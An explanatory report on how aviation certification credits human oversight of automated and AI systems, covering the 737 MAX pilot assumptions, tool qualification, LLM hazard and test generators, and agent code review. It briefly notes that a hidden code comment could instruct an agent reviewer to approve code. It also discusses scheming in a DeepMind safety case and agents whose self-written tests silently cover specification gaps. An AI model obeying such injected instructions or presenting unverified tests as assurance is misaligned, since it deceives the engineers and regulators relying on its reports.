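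The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which gives guidance on safety assessments for large aeroplanes, treats any set of failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent. Failures may share a cause if, for example, one sensor supplies several systems. If the pilot's only view of the runway comes from the aid's own camera, an applicant would struggle to present the pilot as a separate layer of protection against a camera fault.

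An applicant couldn't simply submit this calculation, because engineers don't put a number on either factor in certification practice. They don't assign a failure rate to design errors in the program, just as they don't for other software. According to EASA, the probability calculation for a digital function usually covers only its inputs and the hardware it runs on. Tests of a trained model produce an error rate, but that rate holds only for conditions like those in the tests.

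The FAA doesn't consider it feasible to calculate the probability of crew errors either. If the safety of a design depends on the crew's response, the applicant has to verify that the system gives the necessary indications, that the crew will recognise them, and that the crew can reasonably be expected to act correctly and in time. If the applicant can show this, and the response doesn't overload the crew, the applicant may treat it as successful in the analysis, which sets *m* to zero. Otherwise the task or the system has to change.

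This avoids false precision, since nobody could defend a figure of 0.1 over 0.03 for an emergency that no crew has yet faced. It also leaves no margin if the judgement about the crew is wrong. To limit this risk, the FAA bars applicants from using crew action as a substitute for proper system design and says they should consider what happens if the crew acts late or doesn't act.

### The 737 MAX and the assumed pilot

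Boeing relied on an assumption of this kind for the 737 MAX. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was conventional software, so it has no AI level, but the pilots' authority over it resembled Level 2A. It acted automatically, and the pilots could stop or reverse its commands at any time with switches on their control wheels.

MCAS pushed the nose down when either of two sensors showed that the aircraft was meeting the air at too steep an angle. It did this by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. If the pilots corrected the movement and the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

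The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took part in the two accident investigations and examined how Boeing had certified the system. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) reports that Boeing assumed pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement from a false activation and could counter it with the normal controls, without exceptional skill or strength. Boeing also assumed that they would act immediately to relieve the force on the control column and would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised. FAA guidance told manufacturers to assume "immediate action", but the passage the NTSB quotes gives no time in seconds.

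On this basis, Boeing rated a false activation of MCAS as major, which allows a probability of about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. A catastrophic rating would have required 10⁻⁹, and Boeing would also have had to show that no single failure, such as one bad sensor, could cause the event. The assumption about pilots therefore supplied a value for *m* and also raised the allowed probability by a factor of 10,000.

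Boeing tested the assumption in an engineering simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. Pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the control column get heavier and saw the nose drop. But the testers did not simulate a sensor fault that could cause the movement, so the pilots got none of the other alerts that such a fault would set off.

The crew of Lion Air flight 610 faced several problems at once on 29 October 2018. One angle-of-attack sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the other. As the nose lifted for take-off, the captain's control column began to shake, warning of an approaching stall. The captain's airspeed and altitude readings disagreed with the first officer's. Once the flaps were up, the automatic flight-control software MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The pilots brought it back up, and about five seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. In the last phase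 of the flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots countered each push, but the last few only partly, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 faced similar warnings, with the sensors differing by about 59 degrees. This crew identified the right switches and apparently used them to disconnect the electric trim. But the aircraft was still badly out of trim, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. The flight recorder shows two brief electric trim inputs about half a minute before impact, which suggests the switches were on again. Five seconds after those inputs, MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

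On the first aircraft's previous flight, a different Lion Air crew had faced the same fault and landed safely. They countered several nose-down pushes before the captain disconnected the electric trim. He then reconnected it, saw the problem return and disconnected it for the rest of the flight. Even the crew that recovered didn't respond as Boeing had assumed.

Boeing had concluded that pilots would recognise continuous nose-down movement as a runaway stabiliser, a failure for which they had a procedure. Instead, the crews experienced movement in bursts while other alarms also needed their attention. The NTSB concluded that Boeing hadn't adequately considered how multiple alerts could affect the pilots' response. In AINonline's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019), the board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said that neither crew had responded as Boeing and the FAA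 had expected. The NTSB was working from preliminary accident reports, so its finding concerns the certification process and doesn't fully explain why the aircraft crashed.

The MCAS case is also a clear example of a shared cause, because the same faulty sensor triggered MCAS and set off the alarms that made it harder to recognise. A reviewer who traced the fault from the sensor to the cockpit could have found this defeater before the aircraft entered service.

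### What changed in the American rules

The NTSB asked the FAA to require manufacturers to consider every alert that could accompany a failure. It also asked the FAA to develop sound methods for checking assumptions about pilots. A joint study by the FAA and industry had already reported in 2002 that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design.

Congress responded in December 2020. The U.S. Code's *Pilot training requirements* bars the FAA from certifying a new airliner design unless the applicant has used realistic assumptions about how long pilots take to respond to abnormal conditions. Those assumptions must rest on test data, analysis or another technical method, and must take account of the scientific consensus on human response times. This comes close to requiring evidence for *m*, though more for its timing than its size. However, the ban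 takes effect only once the FAA has issued regulations that the same law calls for.

Since 27 December 2022, US law has required a new airliner design to have an alerting system that separates warnings, cautions and advisories and helps the crew decide what to do first. Applications from before the law are exempt. Congress also banned operating any 737 MAX without further safety enhancements, starting three years after the FAA certifies its largest version, the 737-10. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* adds that the FAA had to review its requirements on human factors in the cockpit.

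The FAA's rule *System Safety Assessments* (2024) took effect in September 2024. Its accompanying guidance replaced a 1988 version and contains the checks on crew response described above. The FAA wrote that the revision carries out an instruction from Congress to emphasise clear documentation of failure modes and of pilots' response times to them. But an applicant who passes the checks can still treat the crew's response as certain to succeed.

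Better methods are still in development. A working group of the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA), an industry body, studied the recommendations that followed the accidents and made 15 of its own, on subjects including pilot response time (GAMA, 2023). The group then published *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024) and *Role & Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluation & Tests* (2025). The choice of pilots matters because a manufacturer's own test pilots may recognise a failure sooner than an ordinary airline crew would. In October 2024, an FAA advisory subcommittee still saw an urgent need for experiments on how alerts should direct a crew's attention (FAA, 2024).

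### Who answers for each premise

The pilots on the accident flights had the authority to stop MCAS, but Boeing, not the pilots, had decided what response to assume, and the FAA had accepted that assumption. As AI systems take on more authority, the person held accountable for a flight may have less influence over the assumptions its safety depends on.

In its 2024 concept paper, EASA treats accountability at Levels 1 and 2 as unchanged from current practice. The end user remains accountable for the operation throughout Level 2, even though their authority falls from full at Level 2A to partial at Level 2B. A pilot at Level 2B could therefore have to answer for a decision that the system made relatively independently.

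EASA can defend holding the pilot accountable as long as the pilot can actually intervene in everything the aid does, as Level 2 requires. The safety argument depends on the same premise. If trials showed that pilots miss half of the aid's dangerous errors, it would be unsafe to rely on pilots to catch these errors, and blaming an individual pilot for missing one would be unfair.

EASA leaves the question open for Level 3, but expects the transfer of authority to need specific consideration. An operator on call can reasonably be held accountable for how they handled an alert, but hardly for an error that never triggered one. At Level 3B there is no end user to hold accountable. The FAA's view that responsibility for an automated task moves to the system's designer is a start, but other organisations have responsibilities too. An airline decides where to use the aid and how many aircraft one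 operator covers, and its mechanics maintain the camera.

An assurance argument would be more useful here if it named an owner for each premise. For the 3A version, the manufacturer could be responsible for the premise that 95% of errors produce an alert. The company that hires, trains and schedules the operators could be responsible for the premise that 10% of responses fail, together with the manufacturer if the alerts turn out to be confusing. Naming owners would establish who has to keep measuring each figure in service and who has to act if it gets worse, though it wouldn't settle who is legally liable after an accident.

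### When nobody describes the oversight

An applicant can't assign an owner to oversight that nobody has described. Barrett and colleagues found this problem in a safety case from outside aviation. Google DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. It reasoned partly that the model would work under oversight comparable to that of human employees, so it would need exceptional stealth to do serious damage.

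Barrett and colleagues found only an abstract description of this oversight. DeepMind hadn't specified the human reviewers' roles, who could approve or stop the model's actions, how quickly they could intervene, or how they would escalate a concern. Nor had it shown that ordinary oversight prevents human employees from causing severe harm. Barrett and colleagues point to Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost more than $460 million within 45 minutes in 2012 after deploying faulty code. They couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had meant it as exploratory research, where such gaps matter less.

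An aviation argument has the same gap if the applicant writes only that the pilot can override the aid at any time. An applicant may also work backwards from the target: if the aid's error rate is 10⁻⁵ and the target is 10⁻⁷, pilots must miss no more than 1% of errors, and the applicant may assume they do so without evidence. A sceptic could reasonably conclude that authorities should give human oversight no credit, because applicants will use it to make up for whatever the technical evidence fails to show.

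A premise about people can be as testable as one about machinery if the applicant states it precisely. "The pilot monitors the landing" is too vague for any experiment to disprove. A testable version might be that airline pilots with the standard training begin a go-around above 100 feet at least 99% of the time when visibility is at least 1,500 metres and the landing aid misplaces the runway by more than ten metres to one side. An experiment could disprove this, and a reviewer could ask why the limit is 100 feet or what happens in visibility of 1,000 metres.

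The 737 MAX shows that stating and testing assumptions about pilots is not always enough. Boeing did both, using a simulator, and kept the failure's "major" rating. It chose the wrong test, because the simulated failure came without the alarms that accompanied the real one. Precise assumptions make such mistakes easier to find, but someone still has to ask what else the crew will see and hear when the sensor fails.

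## When is an engineer's review enough to rely on an AI tool?

Engineers usually have more time than pilots to check an AI tool's work, but their review catches some kinds of error better than others. It works best when they can compare the output with something the tool didn't produce, such as the written requirement for a piece of code. It works much less well when they use the tool to find things nobody has listed yet, such as the ways a flight could go wrong.

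### What AI tools do for engineers

Many of the newer tools use large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and generate new text. *Enabling Digital Transformation in Aerospace* (2026) describes a framework that uses language models with extra training for the job to draft requirements for airborne software. They write the high-level requirements as text and the more detailed ones as design models.

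Xcert AI helps engineers work through certification and compliance requirements. Ryan reported that it was one of ten finalists, out of 50 submissions, in a competition at EASA's AI conference in September 2026. Another finalist analyses aviation safety reports. An EASA event agenda also lists a Lufthansa Group project on a language model for troubleshooting.

*Evaluation of an AI-aided Document Framework for Certification of Novel Aircraft Propulsion* (Stoppa, Katabathula and Frank, 2025), from the German Aerospace Center, lists eight tools that AI could make possible, including one that checks the quality of requirements and one that looks for gaps in development data. The team is building a database of regulations and standards for these tools to draw on. Having people verify the whole database would take an extremely large amount of work, so the team is trying random spot checks, and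 each entry has a field for its verification status. An engineer who asks one of these tools which rules apply may therefore get an answer based on entries that no person has checked.

*BWB and AI*, by the consultancy JDA Solutions, describes how JetZero uses AI agents to design an aircraft whose wings blend into its body. These agents can carry out many steps without anyone reviewing each one. JDA Solutions says no FAA rule or advisory circular covers this kind of design work.

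*Use of Generative AI Tools and Services* (2024), the FAA's rules for its own staff, required human review of all generative AI output for "validity, accuracy and completeness". It also barred staff from citing AI output as direct evidence for a decision, and AIN's *FAA Sets Interim AI Policy* (2025) shows that the ban was still in the 2025 version. Completeness is the hardest of the three to review, because the reviewer has to notice what is missing.

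### How tool qualification works

Aviation used tool qualification to decide when to trust engineering tools long before language models existed. Qualification shows that engineers can rely on a tool when nobody otherwise checks its output. For airborne software, DO-178C sets out when a tool needs qualification, and a companion standard, DO-330, sets out how to qualify it. The tool has to provide at least as much confidence as the work it replaces.

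Engineers qualify a tool for a particular use on a particular project. A tool needs qualification only if it eliminates, reduces or automates work that DO-178C requires. Even then, it needs none if someone fully verifies its output independently of the tool, as the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group for DO-178C and related standards, explains in *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020). The forum gives the example of a compiler, which translates a programmer's code into instructions for the computer. A faulty compiler could put errors anywhere in the software, but projects typically leave it unqualified because they test the compiled result.

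If the tool's job is to check software for faults, someone has to confirm by other means that it didn't miss any it should have found, because reading a report that lists no faults isn't enough.

When nobody verifies the output, the next question is whether the tool could insert an error into the software or only fail to detect one. LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications*, a briefing from a maker of testing tools, sets out the three criteria in DO-178C:

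- **Criterion 1:** the tool's output becomes part of the airborne software, so the tool could insert an error.
- **Criterion 2:** the tool automates a check and could miss an error, and the applicant also uses its result to justify reducing or dropping other work.
- **Criterion 3:** the tool could miss an error, but the applicant relies on it only for the check it performs.

The criterion and the software's assurance level together determine the tool qualification level (TQL), from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5.

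| Use of the tool | Level A software | Level B software | Level C software | Level D software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1: could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Criterion 2: could miss an error, and other work is dropped | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3: could miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A TQL-1 tool must meet 76 objectives, and a TQL-5 tool only 14. Most tools are at TQL-5, where the applicant treats the tool as a black box and needs no records of how its makers developed it.

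Criterion 2 is strict, even though the tool can't change the software, because the applicant uses the tool's result to skip a different check. Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document*, explains that DO-178C relies on several checks in a row so that one can catch what another misses. If the tool can't reach TQL-4, the applicant may still qualify it at TQL-5, but then gets credit only for the check the tool performs.

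### One language model, two jobs

Suppose a team is writing level B software that must warn the crew whenever the difference in fuel between the two wings exceeds 300 kg.

The team asks a language model to draft the code. The draft subtracts the fuel in the right wing from the fuel in the left and gives a warning if the result is more than 300 kg. This is wrong because if the right wing holds 500 kg more fuel, the result is −500 kg and the crew gets no warning. An engineer who reviews the code against the requirement could spot the error. If the engineer misses it, a colleague who writes tests from the requirement will probably include a case with more fuel in the right wing, and that test will fail.

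The model could insert an error, so criterion 1 applies. At level B, it would need qualification to TQL-2 if nobody checked its code. But the team reviews and tests all the code, so the model needs no qualification, and the team can switch models halfway through the project.

Later, the team asks the same model to write the tests and stops checking them by hand. The model writes four, in which the left wing is heavier by 0, 299, 301 and 800 kg. The faulty code passes them all. The tests also run every line and trigger both outcomes, so the coverage figures look perfect and none of the results shows that a test is missing.

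These tests can't introduce an error into the aircraft, but they can fail to detect one. Because nobody verifies them any more, the model now needs qualification. Pothon puts a tool that turns engineers' test cases into test procedures under criterion 3, which means TQL-5. The fuel team's model also chooses the test cases, so the team relies on it for more. If the team then drops the code review because the tests pass, criterion 2 applies, and at level B the model needs TQL-4.

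The change arguably also affects the drafting of the code. The model's code was exempt only because the team verified it independently of the model. If the model misread the requirement, its code and tests may contain the same mistake. The human code review is then the only independent check left, and without it the original exemption would be hard to defend.

### Why a general-purpose model is hard to qualify

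TQL-5 looks achievable for a language model, since the applicant doesn't have to explain how its supplier trained it. The difficulty is describing what the tool should do. Users have to write operational requirements for the tool, check that they are complete, and test the tool against them in the environment where they will use it. If the tool checks code against a style guide, they can list every rule and prepare sample programs with known violations. The obvious requirement for the fuel team's model is that it write tests that would expose any departure from any software requirement, but nobody can prepare the right answers for software requirements that don't exist yet.

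The team could try the model on 500 old requirements and measure how often its tests catch planted errors. This would be useful evidence of the model's success rate, but only on that kind of requirement. DO-330 seems to assume that a tool either meets its requirements or doesn't, and a tool that is right 97% of the time fits that assumption poorly.

From TQL-4 upwards, the applicant also needs requirements that describe every function of the tool, and evidence that it meets them. A general-purpose model can do so many things, from writing tests to translating Portuguese, that no list of its functions would be complete. The Forum for Aeronautical Software adds in a separate paper that tools used to make other tools may also need qualification if nobody verifies their output. For a language model, that could include the programs that filtered its training data. DO-330 lets an applicant fill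 gaps in the records of a tool it bought, but a maker of fuel software can't reconstruct how someone else trained a model.

Updates are another problem. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) tells applicants to analyse the impact of any change to a previously qualified tool or its operating environment. If a supplier updated an online model every few weeks, the team would have to repeat that analysis each time. The team could avoid this by running a fixed copy on its own computers, but it would still have to define what that copy should do.

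It is often easier to leave the model unqualified and verify its output with a conventional tool that the team can qualify, an approach that DO-330's supporting material discusses. A qualified checker can reliably find code that breaks a naming rule or leaves a variable without a value. It can catch a failure to consider the right wing only if someone has written that requirement in a form it can check.

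### EASA's position on AI tools

In its September 2026 paper, EASA applies much the same reasoning to AI tools in approved organisations, which are companies that authorities have approved for work such as designing or maintaining aircraft. If the company fully and independently verifies a tool's output, the tool may not need qualification. If it relies on the output in a safety-related activity without verifying it this way, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. So the fuel team's first use of the model probably wouldn't require qualification, but its second use would.

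EASA's principle covers much more than software. A mechanic who follows an AI tool's troubleshooting advice is relying on it in a safety-related activity, and so is an analyst who reads only the incident reports that a tool has marked as important. EASA wants each area of aviation to have its own risk-based test for when a tool needs qualification, but the paper doesn't supply one. LDRA notes that the text of DO-330 allows its use in other fields, including safety assessment, but Pothon explains that each field has to define its own criteria first.

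Whether an engineer's review is enough depends largely on whether the engineer verifies the tool's answers "fully" and "independently". Reading one in ten answers isn't full verification, and asking the same model whether its answer is correct isn't independent. But neither word specifies how good the check has to be, so an engineer who skims a 400-page document and signs it has formally reviewed all of it. DO-178C limits this problem for code by requiring reviews and tests that can catch each other's mistakes, but many other engineering documents are only reviewed.

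The detailed rules are not yet final. *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, from the drone website 120magl, reports that EASA's November 2025 proposal excludes AI verification tools whose results no person independently checks. Under those specifications, the fuel team could not get approval for its unreviewed tests. EASA may intend to cover such tools elsewhere, since Waller's presentation from the same month, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, shows trustworthy AI tools as a separate line of work from the rulemaking and the concept paper.

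Standards bodies are also working on the subject. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026) lists a draft international standard, ISO 22440, with an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. It also lists ED-324/ARP6983, from the joint European and American committee on AI in aviation, which is planned for publication at the end of 2026.

### HaGen: hazard scenarios from past incidents

Safety analysts who use a language model to look for hazards have no written requirement to check its output against, as the fuel team did for its code. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for this job called HaGen (Hazards Generator). It draws on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, in which NASA collects voluntary, confidential reports from pilots, controllers and others.

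An analyst gives HaGen an outcome, such as damage to the aircraft, and can add circumstances, such as an airline flight on final approach in clear weather. The language model returns a list of factors, including the weather, the phase of flight, the failed component and any human error, and a short narrative of how they combined. The analyst also gets a plausibility score and links to the most similar past reports.

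The team drew 10,000 reports at random and kept the 9,964 that recorded an outcome. They set aside 1,993 of these as a test set and used the rest as material for the models. They tried three small language models, each with and without extra training on 1,000 past reports, and with two kinds of prompt. A zero-shot prompt contained only instructions and the permitted values for each factor, while a few-shot prompt added three past reports with the same outcome. Each of the 12 configurations produced 20 scenarios for each of ten outcomes.

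Mascia and colleagues first counted invalid outputs, meaning those with the wrong format, missing fields, values outside the permitted lists or a different outcome from the one requested.

| Extra training | Prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B | Phi-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Zero-shot | 4% | 47% | 39% |
| No | Few-shot | 13% | 23% | 43% |
| Yes | Zero-shot | 97% | 98% | 86% |
| Yes | Few-shot | 12% | 81% | 81% |

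Few-shot prompting reportedly improved average validity by about 52%, raising the share of valid outputs from about 38% to 58%. This average is correct but a poor guide to what the examples do, because most of the gain comes from Llama with extra training, whose invalid outputs fell from 97% to 12%. Extra training had severely worsened that model's zero-shot performance, and the examples restored it. Without extra training, validity rose only from 70% to about 74%, and the best of these models, Llama, got worse.

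Including examples in the prompt (few-shot prompting) made Llama's scenarios more like real reports. Mascia and colleagues compared the factors in each scenario with those in the closest report from the test set, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). Llama's average distance fell from 0.80 to 0.54 with the examples. The researchers chose this version as their best, although 13% of its outputs were invalid. Its distance from real reports did not differ significantly from that of six older methods, which generate factors without a story.

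In a later hybrid, HaGen+, an older method called evolutionary abduction picks the factors by repeatedly varying combinations and keeping the most plausible ones, and the language model only writes the story. The search uses only permitted values, so it can't produce an invalid list. The quality of the stories also became more consistent, with the standard deviation of their similarity scores falling from 0.12 to 0.02.

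A combination gets a higher plausibility score when more of its parts, alone or together, have occurred at least once with the same outcome. Mascia and colleagues note that this score isn't a probability, since a pattern counts the same whether it occurred once or 500 times. Their formula also needs a correction, because it equates two expressions that give different values, 1.5 and 0.67, for the paper's worked example. An analyst would need to know which expression the software uses before interpreting a score.

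The study used small language models from 2024, and current models would probably make far fewer formatting errors. Newer models wouldn't fix the evaluation's main limitation, which is that it measured how closely scenarios resembled past reports. Mascia and colleagues call this a conservative test because a scenario can be realistic without resembling any report in the set. They suggest that expert ratings could capture such cases. No analysts took part, so the study doesn't show whether analysts would reject HaGen's bad scenarios or notice a hazard that HaGen never produced.

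### Omissions leave nothing to review

An analyst can at least question a bad scenario. The paper accidentally provides an example in its illustration of a typical report. The factors place the event in the climb, after a flight control computer failed. The story describes a warning about the slats, movable surfaces on the front of the wing, as the aircraft prepares to land. The explanation describes an aircraft whose power the pilot couldn't reduce, a problem that appears in neither the factors nor the story. HaGen's validity check covers only format and permitted values, so it could pass a record like this, but a person who reads all three parts can see that they don't fit together.

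Reviewing HaGen's scenarios gives an analyst no clue about the ones it leaves out. Mascia and colleagues excluded the report fields that describe a second aircraft to keep the prompts short, because events with several aircraft are rare in the data. An analyst could judge 1,000 of HaGen's scenarios correctly and never be prompted to consider a second aircraft. The reports also under-represent catastrophic accidents, because people submit them voluntarily about events they noticed and survived. A score based on precedent favours familiar combinations, which is a particular drawback for a new type of propulsion with no incident history.

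Suppose a system has 40 real hazards, and an analyst working alone would find 32 of them. A tool lists 34 of the 40, plus six scenarios that make no sense. The analyst reviews the list, removes the six bad scenarios and adds one hazard the tool missed. Every correction is right, and the review record looks excellent, but five hazards are still missing from the list.

The tool has helped, since the analyst missed five hazards instead of the eight they would have missed alone. But the analyst could have written their own list before opening the tool's. If the analyst misses 20% of hazards and the tool independently misses 15%, both would miss only about one hazard in 40. These numbers are invented, and assuming independence is optimistic because both are more likely to miss obscure hazards. Still, the order of work matters, since an analyst who starts from the tool's list may never search independently.

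Some methods of hazard analysis turn omissions into visible gaps. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), analysts draw a diagram of what controls what, then list each control action, such as opening a fuel valve. For each action they consider four ways it could be unsafe:

- the controller doesn't provide it when the system needs it
- the controller provides it when it does harm
- it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order
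- it stops too soon or lasts too long

If a language model fills in this grid, a reviewer can spot an empty cell without knowing what belongs there. But if the model also drew the diagram and left out a valve, the valve has no row in the grid. A reviewer would have to compare the diagram with the actual fuel system to notice the omission.

An experiment could measure how often analysts accept false scenarios and how often they overlook missing ones. Researchers would take a system whose hazards experts know well, add false scenarios to a tool's list and remove some real ones. They would count how many of each the analysts catch and compare the results with those of a group working without the tool. Both rates matter for EASA's exemption, because a company can't claim to have fully verified a hazard list if its analysts reliably catch false entries but not omissions.

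### Do the AI levels fit engineering tools?

Mascia and colleagues place HaGen at Level 1A, EASA's grade for systems that help a person acquire or analyse information. They reason that experts review and accept every scenario before it enters any document used for certification, and that the model makes no decisions. They don't ask for certification credit, and they leave analysts to classify how severe each hazard is.

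This reading of the definition is fair if a safety analyst counts as an end user. But EASA designed the levels with pilots and controllers in mind, and much of the difference between levels lies in how users monitor the system and intervene while it acts. An analyst reading a list of scenarios in an office has nothing to override in real time.

The fuel software shows a bigger problem with classifying engineering tools by human authority, which matters less than whether people actually check the output. The engineers have full authority to reject any line the language model writes, whether it is drafting code or writing tests, so a scheme based on authority would probably give both uses the same low level. But only the test-writing use needs qualification, because there the engineers stopped checking the output.

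Tool qualification is a better fit for that reason, but it also has a gap. At TQL-5, the applicant doesn't have to explain how the tool was developed. That is reasonable for a program whose rules its users can list and test, but for HaGen, nobody would have to disclose the missing fields for a second aircraft. EASA's guidance for trained models does cover the data, and Mascia and colleagues accept that formal approval would require them to declare which data, outcomes and variables their tool covers. An analyst with that declaration would at least know to use another method to look for conflicts with other aircraft.

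## What happens to review when AI agents do the engineering work?

The team writing the fuel-imbalance warning gave its language model one job at a time, and an engineer could look at each result before asking for the next. An AI agent can work alone through the whole sequence of reading a specification, planning the program, writing the code, and writing and running tests, then fix and retest the code until everything passes. The engineer then gets the finished code, tests and test results together.

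The package may be too big to read properly. A careful reviewer who inspects 150 lines an hour would need about 67 hours to read 10,000 lines, or more than three working weeks at four hours a day. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programming tasks whose reference solutions average 19,500 lines. Inspecting one of that length at the same pace would take 130 hours. The agents' runs typically took two to four hours.

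The package also hides choices that an engineer would once have noticed. Suppose the specification doesn't say what the software should do if one of the fuel gauges stops working. A programmer might ask, but an agent may choose a behavior, write code for it and write a test that expects it. The test then passes, and nobody learns that the specification was incomplete.

*Rethinking Software Engineering for Agentic AI Systems* (Alenezi, 2026) reviewed 23 studies and concluded that checking software, rather than writing it, now limits how fast teams can work. Researchers have studied this mostly outside aviation, on compilers, web services and open-source libraries. JetZero uses agents to design an aircraft, but the aircraft is still in development.

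### The case for ending human code review

Monperrus (2026) argues in *The End of Code Review* that most software no longer needs a human reviewer. He claims that agents can serve every purpose of code review, faster and at lower cost. He also claims that the obvious compromise, in which agents write the code and people must approve it, is a dead end.

Monperrus objects to the compromise because he thinks the reviewer can't keep up. A model can produce hundreds of lines that look right but contain errors nobody can see without running the code or tracing data through all of it. The reviewer approves because the code looks fine, the tests pass and real scrutiny would take too long. Faster agents lengthen the queue, which makes each review more hurried. He would have an independent agent review the code instead, with people stepping in when an agent is unsure or a change is risky.

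This part of the argument is hard to dismiss, because an engineer who has two days to read 67 hours of material will skim it.

The claim that agents already review as well as people has weaker support. Monperrus ran no new experiment, and much of his evidence is a benchmark of real software problems, on which the best agents went from solving under 2% to over 70% in about two years. But those agents were told roughly what each problem was, whereas a reviewer has to notice problems that nobody has reported. He also cites a 2015 study at Microsoft that concluded code reviews "do not find bugs", meaning deep errors of logic. Microsoft's reviewers were commenting on colleagues' changes, while a DO-178C reviewer compares code with a specific written requirement, and other people test the code separately. That kind of review might work better, but it would be unwise to assume so for a package of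 10,000 lines.

Monperrus acknowledges that agents reviewing code have a weakness that human reviewers don't share. Someone could hide an instruction to approve the code in one of its comments, and the agent might follow it. Researchers have no complete defence against this.

Monperrus makes an exception for regulated code where a named person must bear legal responsibility, so he isn't proposing to remove engineers from the approval of flight software. But if he is right about everything else, aviation would be keeping a review that provides only the appearance of assurance.

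DO-178C gives a more specific answer than either keeping or abolishing human review. The number of objectives that need an independent check falls steeply from level A to level D:

| Software level | Objectives | Objectives that need an independent check |
|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 30 |
| B | 69 | 18 |
| C | 62 | 5 |
| D | 26 | 2 |

At level D, the standard doesn't require source code review, so aviation already accepts something like Monperrus's position for software that can cause only minor failure conditions. At levels A and B, a second party has to check that the code meets its requirements. The standard allows a tool to do this if its check is equivalent to a person's. An agent could therefore be the reviewer in principle, but if nobody verified its findings, it would need tool qualification, which is hard to get for a general-purpose model.

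### Does a second agent count as independent?

As with the pilot and the landing aid, a second check adds little if it misses the same faults as the first. If two agents' tests each miss 10% of faults and their misses are unrelated, 1% of faults go undetected. That rises to 5% if the second agent's tests miss half of the faults that the first agent's tests missed.

AI models are likely to make overlapping errors. Two copies of one model learned from the same data, so an ambiguous phrase that misleads one will probably mislead the other. Models from different companies also learn from much of the same public text and code. Even programs that people write independently to one specification tend to fail on the same inputs, as Knight and Leveson showed experimentally in the 1980s.

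In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) tested how much a separate verifier adds. They used three small web-style services, one for managing documents and payments, one for booking rooms and one for lending equipment, each with ten written requirements. A builder, the model Claude Sonnet 5.5, received the specification and a few tests, then wrote a program and more tests. A verifier that initially had seen none of the builder's work wrote its own tests, first from the specification alone and then with the program in view. Sion and April planted 46 faults in correct versions of the services and counted how many each set of tests caught, over five runs per service.

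| Who wrote the tests | Planted faults caught |
|---|---|
| The builder | 85.1% |
| Same model, fresh start, specification only | 90.6% |
| Same model, fresh start, program in view | 93.7% |
| Same model, fresh start, specification first and then program | 95.4% |
| Another company's model (GPT-5.5), specification first and then program | 85.1% |

The builder's programs were correct in all 15 runs, but its tests had gaps. In the payment service, for example, each payment carries a key so that a customer who sends it twice pays only once. The key must be tied to the customer, not the login session, or it stops working when the customer logs in again. The builder got this right every time but never tested it. Its tests missed two planted faults of this type all ten times, while the two-step verifier caught them six times.

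Such gaps matter to an aircraft maker even when the first version of the software is correct, because software changes over an aircraft's life. If an engineer or agent later breaks the untested behaviour, every existing test will still pass.

GPT-5.5 did worse as a checker than a fresh copy of the builder's own model. This doesn't settle whether using different models helps, because Sion and April compared only one pair, and GPT-5.5 may have been weaker at this task. To find out whether two checkers share blind spots, one has to look at which faults both miss.

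The published counts allow a rough check of whether the best verifier's two steps miss faults independently. Across 230 chances to catch a fault, the specification-first tests missed 17 and the tests written with the program in view missed 37. If the misses were unrelated, both sets would have missed the same fault about three times (17 × 37 ÷ 230), but they did so ten times. The overlap should have been small, since the model knew what was in the first set when it wrote the second. Five of the ten came from one fault in the lending service, which every arrangement, including the one with GPT-5.5, missed in every run as originally scored. This is too little data for a general figure, but an applicant who multiplied the two miss rates would have underestimated the rate of shared misses by a factor of nearly four.

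In Sion and April's study, the best independent verifier's tests, used as a simple gate, blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 runs. Many of these false alarms came from a defect in the researchers' test equipment, which ran some tests incorrectly and recorded them as failures. In one run the builder pointed this out and left its code alone. After the defect was corrected, the tests still blocked eight correct programs, mostly because they required behaviour that the specification left open. The study can't show whether an independent verifier would stop a bad program, because the builder never produced one.

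The verifier's questions about the specification may be the most useful result for human oversight. In 91% of runs, a verifier working from the specification alone reported at least one unclear point. Sion and April had deliberately left five such points in the payment service, and the verifier repeatedly raised two of them. An engineer can answer such a question in a minute without reading any code.

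Suppliers to car makers face demands closer to aviation's, since every change needs a review and a link to a requirement. Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues (2026) built a coding assistant for one such supplier, AUMOVIO, and describe it in *Generation and Verification*. Developers can run its checker themselves on any code, because "a check the agent can skip is not a reliable check". Nine developers tried the assistant on live projects for two weeks and reported using the checker more than the tools that write or edit code.

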